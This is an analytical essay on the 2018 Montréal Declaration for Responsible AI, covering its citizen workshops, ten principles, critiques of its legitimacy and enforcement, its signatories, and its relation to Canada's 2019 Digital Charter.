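# The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence and its place in Canadian AI governance

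## How the Declaration was made, 2017 to 2018

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists ten ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI), with 62 numbered clauses under them. Université de Montréal presented a draft in November 2017 and published the final text on 4 December 2018, after a year of meetings with members of the public, researchers and professionals. Anyone may sign it, but signing creates no legal duty.

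Montréal has a large cluster of researchers in deep learning, the technique of training many-layered neural networks used in most recent AI. Its two main institutes in 2017 were Mila and IVADO, which links universities and companies in data science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was scientific director of both. In its March 2017 budget, the Canadian government set aside $125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, one of the first national AI plans. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) ran the strategy, which mainly paid for researchers at Mila and at sister institutes in Toronto and Edmonton. It set no rules for companies that build or use AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and science, was responsible for the strategy and has led most federal AI policy since.

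The Declaration came from outside the federal government. Université de Montréal ran the project with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, and with support from CIFAR. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the university, started the project and directed its scientific work with Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design. Nathalie Voarino, then a doctoral student in bioethics, coordinated that work.

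### From the forum to the launch

The organisers opened with a forum at Montréal's Palais des congrès on 2 and 3 November 2017 and presented their draft at the end. The draft centred on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. *Démarche et méthodologie* (Dilhac and Abrassart, 2018), the organisers' account of their method, names nine drafters, including Bengio, Dilhac, the Michigan philosopher Peter Railton and the McGill computer scientist Joëlle Pineau. The nine kept the wording simple and uncontroversial to leave the public room to interpret and complete it. All nine are also among the 18 people the university credits with the final text.

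Pineau also directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal, a post that the university disclosed in the credits. Dilhac later told the House of Commons ethics committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that industry actors "must stop wanting to write the ethical principles instead of citizens and experts". Pineau, as a member of the drafting committee, was both an expert and an industry actor, though her post is not evidence that Facebook shaped any clause.

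The workshops began on 16 February 2018 with about thirty students at a winter school, according to Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. Through March and April the organisers held "citizen cafés" in public libraries in and around Montréal and in Québec City. They also ran two full-day sessions, one at the Société des arts technologiques in Montréal on 13 March and one at the Musée de la civilisation in Québec City on 6 April. On 14 June they released the results in Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018).

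Smaller and more specialised sessions followed in the autumn. A coalition of arts organisations met on 25 September, a workshop took place at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris on 9 October, some fifty trade union officials and employees met on 17 October, and students discussed the results the next day. The subjects also widened. Participants in Paris debated democracy and fake news, the environment, and AI at work, according to Université de Montréal's *Co-construction workshop in Paris*. The Declaration was launched on 4 December before an audience of about 500.

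### Inside a workshop

The organisers called their method co-construction. Experts first wrote a set of principles. Citizens and stakeholders then tested them on concrete cases, proposed changes to them, and recommended policies. Dilhac and Abrassart insist that this differed from an opinion poll because they wanted reasons and proposals from people who had first received some information.

Each library café lasted about three hours. The scientific directors explained what AI is, which ethical questions it raises and what they expected of participants. Participants also received a booklet with the draft's principles, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations. They then split into groups, each with a facilitator. Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* gives the group size as five to eight. Participants stayed at one table, instead of changing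 tables at intervals as in an ordinary "world café", so that the discussion could go deeper.

Each table received a short story set in Québec in 2025. The team had written 18 of these for the winter sessions, covering five sectors: education, health, justice and predictive policing, work, and the smart city. Participants wrote the problems they saw on sticky notes, matched them to the draft's principles and discussed them for about an hour. They chose two or three as priorities, in some groups by voting with coloured stickers. Then they worked backwards from 2025 to the present and asked what Québec should put in place between 2018 and 2020. Finally, they wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper from 2020 announcing one of their measures, and the facilitators summed up for the whole room. The full-day sessions followed the same order, with more time for recommendations.

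In one of the education stories, set on 28 August 2025, a teacher named Carmen gives each pupil in her sixth-year class an electronic bracelet linked to AlterEgo, an AI that assists teachers. Sensors in the bracelets and the pupils' tablets detect stress and lapses of attention, and the software tracks changes in reading speed to find children who do not understand the text. AlterEgo recommends exercises for each child and suggests which parts of a lesson to drop. Carmen has a reason to welcome it because the year before, she noticed one boy's learning difficulties very late, and a talk with his parents about a possible attention disorder went badly. The parents at the demonstration are mostly charmed, and one father asks whether AlterEgo will mark the exams too.

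Participants at one table quickly turned to the data, asking how long the school would keep it, who could see it, and whether a child would have to live with "his profile" for an entire school career. They saw a real risk of discrimination and proposed training in digital literacy so that teachers, pupils and parents would understand the consequences of using such data. Another table, in Québec City, stressed the need for several kinds of learning environment. Teachers' expertise was a wider worry, and six of the nine education tables gave priority to the principle of knowledge, largely because they expected AI to change the relation between teacher and pupil.

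The final text has clauses that fit this discussion well. Clause 7.4 warns against locking individuals into a user profile and mentions education, and clause 2.4 calls for digital literacy. This similarity does not establish that either clause came from the AlterEgo tables, since participants at tables in other sectors had similar worries.

### How many took part, and who they were

The usual figures, 15 workshops and over 500 participants, are approximate. The organisers sometimes say the workshops ran for three months and sometimes from February to October, and Dilhac told MPs there were more than 20 events over eight months. *Rapport des résultats des ateliers de coconstruction de l'hiver* (Voarino, Vézy and colleagues, 2018) counts 45 tables in the winter sessions: 12 on health, 11 on the smart city, nine on education, eight on justice and policing, and five on work. Dilhac and Abrassart's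 timetable allows for at most ten people a table, or 450 in all, so the total of over 500 probably includes looser discussions and the autumn sessions. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent in written briefs.

The organisers recruited participants openly, not by random selection. University faculties and research centres reached people who already developed or used AI. To reach the general public, the organisers used social media and partners' websites, but each library's local efforts mattered most. One session, at the Maison d'Haïti in Montréal on 25 April, brought secondary school pupils together with retired people from the neighbourhood. They began with a story about a smart refrigerator and went on to talk about cooking as a human relationship, a theme that had not come up elsewhere in discussions of the same story.

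Dilhac and Abrassart report near parity between men and women. Most participants had post-secondary education, and the largest age group was 19 to 34. Their chart of participants by sex covers 227 people, fewer than half of the reported total. They had named social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin as the kinds of diversity that good deliberation needs, but their profile of participants covers only sex, age, schooling and sector of activity. Readers cannot tell from it whether many poorer or racialised Quebecers took part.

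The mix of participants also varied widely from table to table. Dilhac and Abrassart describe two deliberations at length. The first, on self-driving cars, involved eight citizens in a Montréal library, all interested in new technology and used to walking or cycling with their families. The second, on job losses in a logistics company, brought together nearly ten researchers and other experts with a single citizen, who had already attended a library workshop. Both count as co-construction, but only the first looks much like a public consultation.

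### From seven values to ten principles

Voarino and colleagues recorded which of the draft's principles each table treated as a priority. A table could choose several.

| Value in the 2017 draft | Tables giving it priority (of 45) | Place in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 29 | Kept |
| Autonomy | 26 | Kept |
| Privacy | 25 | Kept, as privacy and intimacy |
| Well-being | 23 | Kept |
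| Knowledge | 21 | No principle of its own; digital literacy is in 2.4, intelligibility in 5.1 |
| Justice | 21 | Now two principles, equity and diversity inclusion |
| Democracy | 16 | Kept, as democratic participation |

Solidarity, prudence and sustainable development are new headings.

The best-documented change is the split of the justice principle in two. Dilhac and Abrassart report that participants used "justice" for two concerns, discrimination by biased systems and the unfair sharing of AI's benefits, and that this could justify two principles. Participants at all five tables on work gave justice priority and raised both concerns. The prudence principle also has a stated origin in the workshops, where participants kept returning to whether they could trust AI systems to be reliable. Dilhac and Abrassart likewise trace the environmental sustainability principle to participants' questions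 about natural resources.

The origin of the solidarity principle is less clear. Dilhac and Abrassart do not include it in their list of new principles that came out of the workshops, although Dilhac singled it out before MPs as a principle that other AI declarations lacked. The closest demand from participants was for good human relationships between professionals and the people they serve, which they filed under well-being. The drafters may have developed the principle from that demand or introduced it themselves.

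Some suggestions did not become principles. Participants wanted one on explicability, meaning that people should be able to understand an algorithmic decision and respond to it, and the drafters put that idea under democratic participation. One group on justice and policing was ready to add "agentivity", a person's capacity to change course, because it feared that an algorithm would treat people as fixed by their past, but the final list has no such principle. Participants at some tables made more radical proposals, such as nationalising AI and making its programmers civil servants. The eight recommendations in Université de Montréal's press release *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018) include nothing similar.

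The drafters thus made the final decisions, as Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge. They write that expert committees worked on the workshop results and that the choice of principles also reflected a concern for balance and coherence, for which no formula exists, so the Declaration is not a plain record of what participants said. The method also favoured continuity, because participants had the seven principles in front of them and sorted their worries under those headings. The survival of six of the seven in some form is therefore weak evidence that the public would have arrived at them unprompted.

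### The claim to democratic legitimacy

Dilhac gave MPs three reasons for consulting citizens as well as experts. First, AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say. Second, it raises dilemmas in which values conflict, and in a diverse society experts have no special authority to rank those values. Third, people will not trust AI, or those who build it, unless they have taken part in the discussion.

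He and Abrassart also borrow an argument about group judgement from the marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right and judges independently of the others, a majority vote is more reliable than any one member, and becomes more so as the group grows. For example, if each person is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time. The organisers admit that discussion breaks the condition of independence, but they reply that well-run discussion makes each person more competent and that many small groups can make up for the lack of one large one.

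Condorcet's theorem is weak support here because it applies to questions with a correct answer, while Dilhac and Abrassart themselves describe AI ethics as a choice between legitimate values. Their groups also shared the same stories, booklet and principles, so the 45 tables did not amount to 45 independent judgements. The simpler democratic argument, that those affected should be heard, does not need the theorem.

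The legal scholar Jennifer Raso argues that the public record of the process leaves out exactly who took part, what the discussions were like, what information participants received and how far they could dissent. Raso also argues that the organisers avoided conflict by choosing a team with no specialists in race, disability, media, or science and technology studies, fields with a long record of criticising technological systems. Raso further objects that the workshops dwelt on hypothetical futures instead of examining algorithmic tools already in use, for instance in border security and facial recognition.

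Raso overstates the case about the record. Dilhac and Abrassart print the names of some 220 participants who agreed to be named, the timetables, summaries of all 18 winter stories, the full text of five of them, and the two long accounts of deliberations. Seven of the 18 credited drafters are on the list of participants. The organisers argue that experts who join in as citizens have less authority over the others. The objection about dissent is stronger. Voarino and colleagues counted an issue or a solution only when a table had agreed on it, so a minority view could be quoted but would not appear in the figures.

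Some participants and observers asked whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it, and whether criticizing it would be more useful. Dilhac and Abrassart call these objections fair, but answer that criticism alone will not stop or redirect innovation, and that the critics should join the deliberation. That is a reasonable case for taking part, but the workshops left little room for someone who thought Québec should do without a given system altogether, because the task at every table was to prepare for responsible deployment.

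The organisers set the hypothetical cases in 2025 to address controversies before they became entrenched. Several were still close to existing practice, including one about an algorithm that predicts reoffending and another about the screening of job applicants. But a story about a fictional Sylvia who hacks a refrigerator requires less of a government than an inquiry into a tool its own officials use, where the people affected could testify.

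Writing in The Conversation in December 2018, Bengio described the Declaration as the product of a "vast consensus" and said that "all forms of expertise" had gone into it. The claim about expertise is too strong, given the fields that Raso lists. The consensus was only among the volunteers who came and the academics who drafted the text, and nobody asked the wider public to approve the final version. In their summary, Dilhac and Abrassart describe the recommendations as having strong democratic legitimacy, but the evidence supports the more modest claim in their chapter on method, of "a certain" legitimacy, enough to open a political debate.

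## What the December 2018 text says

The final text contains a short guide for readers, a preamble, the ten principles with their 62 sub-principles, and a glossary. It is addressed to anyone who takes part in AI development, people who write rules for AI or want to contest it, and politicians. Most clauses concern an artificial intelligence system (AIS), which the glossary defines as any computing system that uses AI algorithms, whether software, a connected object or a robot.

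The published versions differ. The English PDF from Université de Montréal has all 62 clauses. The project's web page, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, prints clause 2.2 twice and omits 2.3, which bars public institutions from using AIS to promote or discredit a conception of the good life. The French version, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018), uses stronger verbs than the English in some clauses and weaker ones in others. The clause on users being able to recognise a chatbot has "must" in French and "should" in English, while the rule that a human takes the final decision has "should" in French and "must" in English. The drafters never explain the difference between the two verbs, so readers can't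 conclude much from it.

### The rules for reading

The Declaration does not rank its ten principles, although circumstances can give one more weight than another. Readers must interpret them consistently, so that conflicts do not prevent their application. As a general rule, one principle stops applying where another's field of application begins. More than one reading is legitimate, but each must be coherent. The preamble gives all the principles the aim of protecting and developing fundamental human capacities, with attention to the local social, cultural, political and legal setting.

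As an example, Dilhac told MPs in testimony published on openparliament.ca that privacy is generally a matter of human dignity, but may count for less in medicine if using the data improves patients' health (well-being) and each patient consents (autonomy). The rules work well in this case, largely because consent removes most of the conflict. Clause 3.7 already lets people donate their data to research. A hospital would find it harder to justify training a diagnostic system on the records of 100,000 former patients it could not reach, because the system could improve health but the hospital could not get the patients' consent. Dilhac and Abrassart accept that such cases will remain. They write that no ranking of values can overcome the dilemmas AI raises and that nobody can hope for single, final solutions.

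The drafters also left the text open to revision. Dilhac and Abrassart thought it unreasonable to call any declaration complete in a field with major innovations every two to five years, and they wanted a permanent institution to continue the work. The Declaration names no body to revise it and sets no timetable or procedure for doing so.

### The ten principles

1. Well-being: AIS must increase the well-being of all sentient beings. They may cause ill-being only where this brings a greater well-being that people could not reach otherwise (1.4).
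2. Autonomy: AIS must respect people's autonomy and give them more control over their lives. The clauses rule out oppressive surveillance that imposes a way of life (2.2), systems built to spread lies or propaganda (2.5), and designs that create dependence by capturing attention (2.6).
3. Privacy and intimacy: People must have extensive control over their personal data (3.6) and a right to disconnect in private life (3.3). Nobody may use AIS to imitate a person's voice or appearance in order to damage that person's reputation or manipulate others (3.8).
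4. Solidarity: AIS must be compatible with the bonds between people and between generations. They should not replace people in work that depends on good human relationships (4.3).
5. Democratic participation: AIS must be intelligible, justifiable and open to democratic scrutiny and control. This principle has ten clauses, more than any other, including a duty to report errors, security breaches and data leaks (5.4).
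6. Equity: AIS must not create, reinforce or reproduce discrimination (6.1), and their development must reduce social inequality (6.3). Working conditions must be acceptable at every stage, from mining through data processing to recycling (6.4).
7. Diversity inclusion: AIS must not make behaviour and opinions uniform (7.1), and the teams that develop them must reflect the diversity of society (7.3).
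8. Prudence: Everyone involved in AI development must anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible and act to avoid them. In sectors that pose significant dangers, businesses and public institutions should share the flaws they discover worldwide (8.5).
9. Responsibility: AIS must not lessen human responsibility for decisions. Only human beings can answer for a decision that follows an AIS's recommendation (9.1), and people who negligently let an AIS commit an offence are responsible for it (9.4).
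10. Sustainable development: AIS must be compatible with "strong" environmental sustainability, under which artificial capital cannot make up for lost natural resources. Hardware and data centres must aim for the greatest energy efficiency (10.1) and the least electronic waste (10.2).

The Declaration's concern for all sentient beings was unusual in 2018. *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA* (Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne, 2018), part of the project's own report, compared the 2017 draft with seven other documents on AI ethics and found that none of the seven mentioned animal welfare.

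### Clauses with definite requirements

Some clauses are general enough to apply to almost any technology. Clause 1.1, for instance, requires AI systems to help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions. Other clauses set out specific actions for developers or officials.

Under clause 5.2, people who use an AIS or are affected by its decisions should be able to get a justification in language they understand. It must set out the most important factors and take the form people would demand of a human making the same kind of decision. A bank that refuses a loan would have to tell the applicant, for example, that her debts were too high for her income. A page of code or a credit score alone would not be enough. Clause 5.1 adds that the system must be intelligible to its creators, which, according to the glossary, means that someone with the necessary knowledge can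 understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. This is hard to achieve for a large neural network, because its makers know the mathematics but often cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output.

Public authorities and the stakeholders concerned must always have access to the code of algorithms, including private ones, for verification and control, with no exception for trade secrets (5.3). Before a system goes on the market, whether free or paid, it must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity and undergo tests that the authorities can examine (8.3). Clause 5.9 is much easier to comply with. Under it, chatbot users should easily be able to identify whether they are dealing with an AI system or a person.

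Clause 9.2 requires a human to make the final decision wherever someone's life, quality of life or reputation is affected, and that decision should be free and informed. An official who approves 300 recommendations a day without time to open the files would not meet this standard. The English text, unlike the French, limits the rule to cases where "time and circumstance permit". This exception makes sense for automatic emergency braking in a car, but an office with a backlog could also use it to justify leaving final decisions to an AI system.

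Humans must always make the decision to kill, and responsibility for it must not be transferred to an AIS (9.3). The Declaration does not define "decision". A soldier who approves each target clearly makes one, but it is less clear whether a commander does when releasing a weapon that will choose its own targets over the next six hours.

Under clause 9.5, it is not reasonable to blame the people involved in developing or using an AIS for harm it causes if it has proved reliable and was used as intended. The glossary sets a very low threshold for reliability, a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent, which it describes as "strictly superior to chance". A system that got 490 of every 1,000 benefit claims wrong would count as reliable. Even a high success rate proves little by itself. If two claims in 100 are fraudulent, a program that approves every claim is right 98 per cent of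 the time but catches no fraud. The strict requirements in 8.3 suggest that the drafters had a higher standard in mind, but 9.5 does not refer to those requirements. Because the clause concerns blame, it also leaves open whether the victim should receive compensation.

### Should a developer publish a model's weights?

A neural network's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose a company has trained a powerful general model and must decide whether to publish its weights.

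Several clauses favour publication. Clause 5.10 states that AI research should remain open and accessible to all, 6.7 supports shared algorithms and open data, and 7.6 aims to prevent monopolies. Montréal Declaration Responsible AI quotes a similar proposal from one workshop group, that research programmes foster open-source algorithms to lower costs, increase transparency and avoid social and regional discrimination. Clauses 8.1 and 8.2 weigh against publication. Clause 8.1 calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses of AI research. Under 8.2, it is prudent to restrict access to an algorithm when its misuse endangers public health or safety and is highly probable.

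Neither principle outranks the other, so the company has to decide when prudence should override openness. The extreme cases are easy. If the model only translates recipes, the company should publish the weights. If tests show that the model helps novices make a dangerous pathogen, and the company has good reason to expect that some will do so, it should withhold them. Clause 5.5 supports this reading, because it exempts dangerous algorithms from the rule that public authorities must disclose the code they use to make decisions.

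Most real choices about releasing a model are harder. Suppose the company estimates a 1 per cent chance that someone will use the weights to cause 100,000 deaths. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but clause 8.2 does not apply because the misuse is improbable. The clause does apply to a second model with a 90 per cent chance of causing ten deaths, although its expected toll is only nine. The prudence principle as a whole supports caution with the first model too, because it includes a duty to anticipate harm as far as possible. But the Declaration sets no threshold for that caution and gives no method for weighing probability against severity.

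The English and French versions can also lead to different conclusions, because the English requires the misuse to be highly probable and the French requires the danger to be. If people will almost certainly try to build a weapon with the model but will very probably fail, only the English wording arguably supports restriction.

The company could compromise by publishing its research paper, keeping the weights private, and letting public authorities inspect the system under 5.3. That would partly satisfy both 5.10 and 8.2. It would also leave smaller firms dependent on the company for access, which is the kind of monopoly that 7.6 was written to prevent.

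Under the reading rules, one principle ends where another's field begins, but the rules don't define how far prudence's field extends, which is what the company needs to know. Two companies could read the Declaration coherently and in good faith and make opposite choices. Each would also judge its own case, since the text gives the decision to nobody else, and a developer may profit from publishing the weights or from keeping them secret.

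### What the text leaves out

The Declaration has no means of enforcement and creates no body to monitor signatories, hear complaints or impose penalties. Speaking to MPs, Dilhac compared it with the Declaration of Helsinki, the also non-binding statement of ethics for medical research, and said the next task was to turn the Montréal principles into industrial standards. Raso (2024) compares the Montréal Declaration with the ethical codes of engineers and lawyers, which can be just as broad but are backed by licences, complaints procedures and officials who can punish.

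The Declaration also assigns few duties. The subject of many clauses is the AI system, and software cannot have duties. Clause 6.1, for example, forbids discriminatory systems but does not specify whether the company that trained the system, the ministry that bought it or the supplier of the data must check for discrimination. A few clauses do name a responsible party, such as public institutions in 2.3 and health care systems in 4.4.

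No clause deals directly with an AIS that escapes human control. The 2017 draft came closer because its autonomy principle called for responsible control of the autonomy of computer systems, but the drafters dropped this wording from the final text. Gibert and colleagues, who quote the draft principle, noted that the other documents they examined focused on human autonomy. Clause 5.7 requires that people can verify at all times that AIS are doing what they were programmed for, and 5.4 requires reports of unexpected effects. Both would help someone notice a system acting against its developers' wishes. Clauses 9.2 and 9.3 reserve certain decisions for humans, which limits what an AIS may do on its own, but no clause requires that people be able to shut down a system that oversteps those limits.

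The drafters could have drawn on existing work on long-term issues. These were a main theme of the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a 2017 conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. Bengio took part in that conference, although his best-known warnings about loss of control came years after the Declaration.

### Raso's two distinctions

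Raso argues that the Declaration separates artificial from natural intelligence too sharply. The preamble presents AI as autonomous systems that perform tasks once thought possible only for natural intelligence. Raso points out that people never processed large quantities of information alone. They needed instruments, records, colleagues and institutions, just as AI needs people to design it and to collect and label its data. A text that contrasts the machine with the individual misdescribes how a benefits office or a border agency reaches a decision, and makes it harder to see who should change what.

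Several clauses count against this because they treat AI as the product of many people and things. Clause 6.4 covers workers from the mine to the data-processing centre, 6.5 treats users' online activity as labour, and 10.1 to 10.3 cover the hardware and infrastructure. Raso concedes that the clauses on democratic participation also imply many actors. The drafters did not believe in a deep technical divide between humans and machines either. Dilhac and Abrassart write that even human intelligence is largely algorithmic, and they cite the abacus and Pascal's calculating machine as earlier ways of mechanising calculation, but they reserve the choice of ends for humans.

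The objection is stronger against the responsibility principle. Clause 9.2 puts one human at the end of the process, as though the database, the default options and the workload did not shape that person's judgement. Raso proposes that statements of principle give each actor in the system specific obligations according to their place in it, which would also help with the missing duties.

Raso also distinguishes between future and present harm, arguing that the Declaration treats harm as something that may come later and so ignores what algorithmic systems have already done, especially to vulnerable communities. Much of the wording is about the future, starting with "development" in the title. But 6.1 forbids AIS to reproduce discrimination, which presupposes that discrimination already exists, and according to the glossary, training data can reinforce outdated ways of organising society.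 Dilhac and Abrassart trace the rise of decision algorithms to hospital triage and heart attack prediction in the 1950s, and observe that these uses already raised the question of who is responsible for an error.

The Declaration therefore recognizes that the problem has a history, but it draws few practical consequences from it. Its clauses name no existing system, and none requires anyone to withdraw a harmful system from service or make amends to the people it has hurt.

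Raso goes too far in inferring from 6.2, which opposes domination based on power, wealth or knowledge, that hierarchies of race and gender "appear perfectly acceptable". Clause 6.1 explicitly rules out discrimination on ethnic and sexual grounds. Raso also suspects that the phrase "all sentient beings" could be used to divide people into sentient and non-sentient, but Gibert and colleagues more plausibly read it as extending moral concern beyond humans. Raso makes a better point in asking who decides, under 1.4, whose greater well-being justifies whose suffering, a question the text does not answer.

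The justice principle in the 2017 draft listed age and mental and physical abilities among the grounds of discrimination. Clause 6.1 of the 2018 text mentions neither, although its list is open-ended and could still cover them. The omission of abilities lends some support to Raso's complaint that the team included no specialist in disability.

### Does the text absorb criticism?

In their 2020 article *How to Translate Artificial Intelligence?*, the social scientists Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin argue, as Raso summarises it, that the Declaration defines in advance the problems it claims to solve and gives each actor a limited part in solving them. They say it mentions dangers only to "signify a vague sense of awareness", so that criticism ends up "more or less neutralized, if not recycled". They also object that it avoids the questions of whether AI technologies are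 safe, whether anyone should develop them, and whether the law should ban some kinds of surveillance.

The preamble fits this description well. It presents AI's first danger as the illusion that people can master the future through calculation, and it calls rule by algorithm an old pipe dream. Critics of technocracy could have written the passage, but no clause forbids a government from ruling by numbers. Similarly, clause 6.2 says AIS development must help eliminate domination, a huge demand that a company could endorse without changing any product. Dilhac and Abrassart treated their own critics in much the same way, calling the objections fair and inviting the critics to take part.

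Other clauses are harder to reconcile with the charge. Clause 8.3 makes safety a condition of release. Clauses 2.2 and 3.1 exclude some surveillance, though the word "oppressive" in 2.2 is open to dispute and neither clause names a technology such as facial recognition. Clause 6.4 would require a company to look into the pay and hours of the people who label its data, which few firms would bring up just to appear aware.

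The argument, as Raso reports it, is also difficult to refute, because it faults the drafters for ignoring any criticism they leave out and for recycling any they include. A fairer test is whether a critic could show that a particular signatory has broken a clause. Clause 5.9 passes easily, since anyone can open a company's chatbot and see whether it identifies itself. Clauses 5.3 and 8.3 pass if the authorities disclose whether they have had access to the code and the tests. Clauses 1.1 and 6.2 fail, because almost any company could claim to comply. Clause 6.4 is specific enough that a company could clearly break it, but the company and its contractors hold most of the evidence.

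## Signatories, the Digital Charter and GPAI

### Who has signed

Three years after the launch, 2,369 individuals and 198 organisations had signed the Declaration, according to Abitbol (2021). The organisers' public list, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, had 277 entries in September 2024 and 306 in both January and May 2026. The number of organisations is slightly lower because at least one firm appears twice, as Prologue.AI and Prologue AI.

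Private companies make up 25 of 50 entries drawn from that list and its French counterpart, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*. Most of the others are non-profits, public institutions or professional orders, the bodies that regulate professions in Québec. Nineteen of the 50 are outside Canada, in countries including France, Tanzania and Indonesia. Most of the signatories that Montréal Declaration Responsible AI features most prominently are from Québec, including the City of Montréal, McGill University, Mila, Université de Montréal's hospital (the CHUM) and the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), the province's financial regulator.

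The organisers do not seem to screen signatories much. One signatory is the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich", and Užupis is an artists' district of Vilnius that declared itself a republic. The Parti libéral du Québec, a political party, is listed as a government institution. A signature therefore shows sympathy with the principles but is weak evidence of what the signatory does.

The National Research Council, the federal government's research agency, has signed the Declaration. Its signature matters more for federal policy than the others do, but it does not commit ISED or the Treasury Board, which wrote the federal rules and principles compared below.

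### Guides, consultations and an observatory

In December 2022 the organisers published an activity report on the Declaration's first four years (Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, 2022). It covers the main projects that publicised or applied the principles, including some only "inspired by" them, and sets priorities for later work. The organisers consulted the Declaration's authors, partners and signatory organisations. "Inspired by" is a loose criterion, and all three groups had some interest in a long list of projects.

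Montréal Declaration Responsible AI's *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*, on the project's website, presents ten initiatives whose links to the text vary a lot. The CHUM's 2022 guide for people who develop or use AI in health care is based on the ten principles. The AMF's 2021 report on AI in finance came out of two years of work with Dilhac and his research group, Algora Lab, so it is linked to the Declaration at least through the people involved. In 2020, Mila and Algora Lab ran about 50 deliberative sessions for UNESCO, with 611 participants from 54 countries. The sessions used the co-construction method, but participants discussed a text by UNESCO's own experts. None of the ten initiatives is a federal policy, although the organisers had good reason to mention one.

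Another of the ten is a "reflexivity grid", which helps AI professionals and policymakers think through the ethics of a system and also follows the Declaration's ten principles. Its designers belong to the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technologies (OBVIA), a research network based at Université Laval in Québec City.

Québec announced the observatory on 3 December 2018, the day before the Declaration's launch. Rémi Quirion, the province's chief scientist, said at the launch that the observatory would almost certainly build on the Declaration's principles. The organisers' first recommendation, published the same day, was for an organisation to study the social effects of AI and subject it to independent citizen scrutiny. The observatory does the research but not the citizen scrutiny. It was announced too early to be a response to the published recommendation,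 but it shared a backer with the Declaration, the Fonds de recherche du Québec, and its director, Lyse Langlois, is one of the Declaration's 18 credited drafters.

### What signatories say they do

The only study of how signatories apply the Declaration is small. *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (Bretel, 2023) set out to examine the Declaration's real effect on organisations, especially in Québec. Alexandre Bretel, a French doctoral student in AI ethics, spent three months at Mila in autumn 2023, contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations, interviewed about ten, and searched company websites and documents. Respondents included investment funds, software publishers, start-ups, artists, human rights institutes and centres that help people in difficulty.

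Many signatories had only a distant connection with computing. They read the Declaration as a general code of ethics, and some came to it after harassment, plagiarism, identity theft or a bereavement. Respondents often used "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics. When Bretel asked how to put the principle into practice, one said that young people must learn the golden rule. Another, from the social economy, described elected boards and one vote per person.

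Respondents closer to the technology gave more specific answers but disagreed with each other. One company, whose software could end up in self-driving cars or medical robots, accepted responsibility for the software's results but thought its share was small. Another respondent said designers should answer for every consequence of their algorithms, which is stricter than clause 9.5 of the Declaration. The engineers in that respondent's organisation left responsibility to the ethicist who supervised the project. Some respondents also took "democracy" to mean wide access to AI tools, whereas the Declaration's fifth principle is mainly about public scrutiny and control.

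Bretel concludes that the organisations are still working out the ethical and legal problems they face, and that the Declaration's concepts do not need updating, even for generative AI. About ten interviews are too few to generalise much from. Roughly one organisation in 15 agreed to talk, and those that did were probably more interested in ethics than the rest. Even if Bretel had picked 11 signatories at random, more than a fifth of all signatories could still share a practice that none of the 11 mentioned. Bretel also reports that responsibility received more attention than any other principle, but the interviews were mostly about responsibility.

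Dilhac co-supervised the study and Université de Montréal helped pay for it, although its findings are unflattering to the Declaration. The study's larger weakness is that Bretel gives no example of an organisation that changed a product or dropped a project because it had signed. The interviews are useful evidence of how signatories understand the text, but the Declaration's effect on their conduct is still unknown.

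### The Digital Charter

Navdeep Bains, then the minister in charge of ISED, launched the Digital Charter on 21 May 2019, less than six months after the Declaration. Each has ten principles and followed a 2018 public consultation whose meetings drew a little over 500 participants.

The federal consultation was separate from the Declaration's. Bains opened it on 19 June 2018, and by October it had held 30 round tables with more than 550 people, according to the Government of Canada in *Canada's Digital Charter*. Canadians also submitted about 1,900 ideas online. Bains led some of the round tables and appointed six "digital innovation leaders" to run the others. The government names the six in *Canada's Digital Charter in Action*. They came from business, law and universities, and none of them is among the Declaration's drafters. The leaders asked about skills, business innovation, and privacy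 and trust, so AI was only one subject among many.

The Government of Canada's news release *Minister Bains announces Canada's Digital Charter* (2019) and the Charter's own page both attribute the Charter to these consultations, and neither names the Declaration.

| Digital Charter | Closest match in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| 1. Universal access | Access to digital tools (6.6), digital literacy (2.4) |
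| 2. Safety and security | Reliability and security before release (8.3) |
| 3. Control and consent | Control over personal data (3.6) |
| 4. Transparency, portability and interoperability | Partly 3.6; nothing on moving data between services |
| 5. Open and modern digital government | Partly 5.5, on public authorities' code |
| 6. A level playing field | Avoiding monopolies (7.6) |
| 7. Data and digital for good | Well-being (1.1), open data (6.7) |
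| 8. Strong democracy | No systems built to spread lies or propaganda (2.5) |
| 9. Free from hate and violent extremism | None |
| 10. Strong enforcement and real accountability | None; the Declaration has no penalties |

The Declaration and the Digital Charter overlap mostly in subjects that any policy on data would cover. They match most closely on personal data, but federal privacy law had already made consent a general rule for businesses in 2000. The Charter's ninth principle fits a different source, the Christchurch Call against terrorist and extremist content online, which Canada had joined in Paris six days before the Charter's launch.

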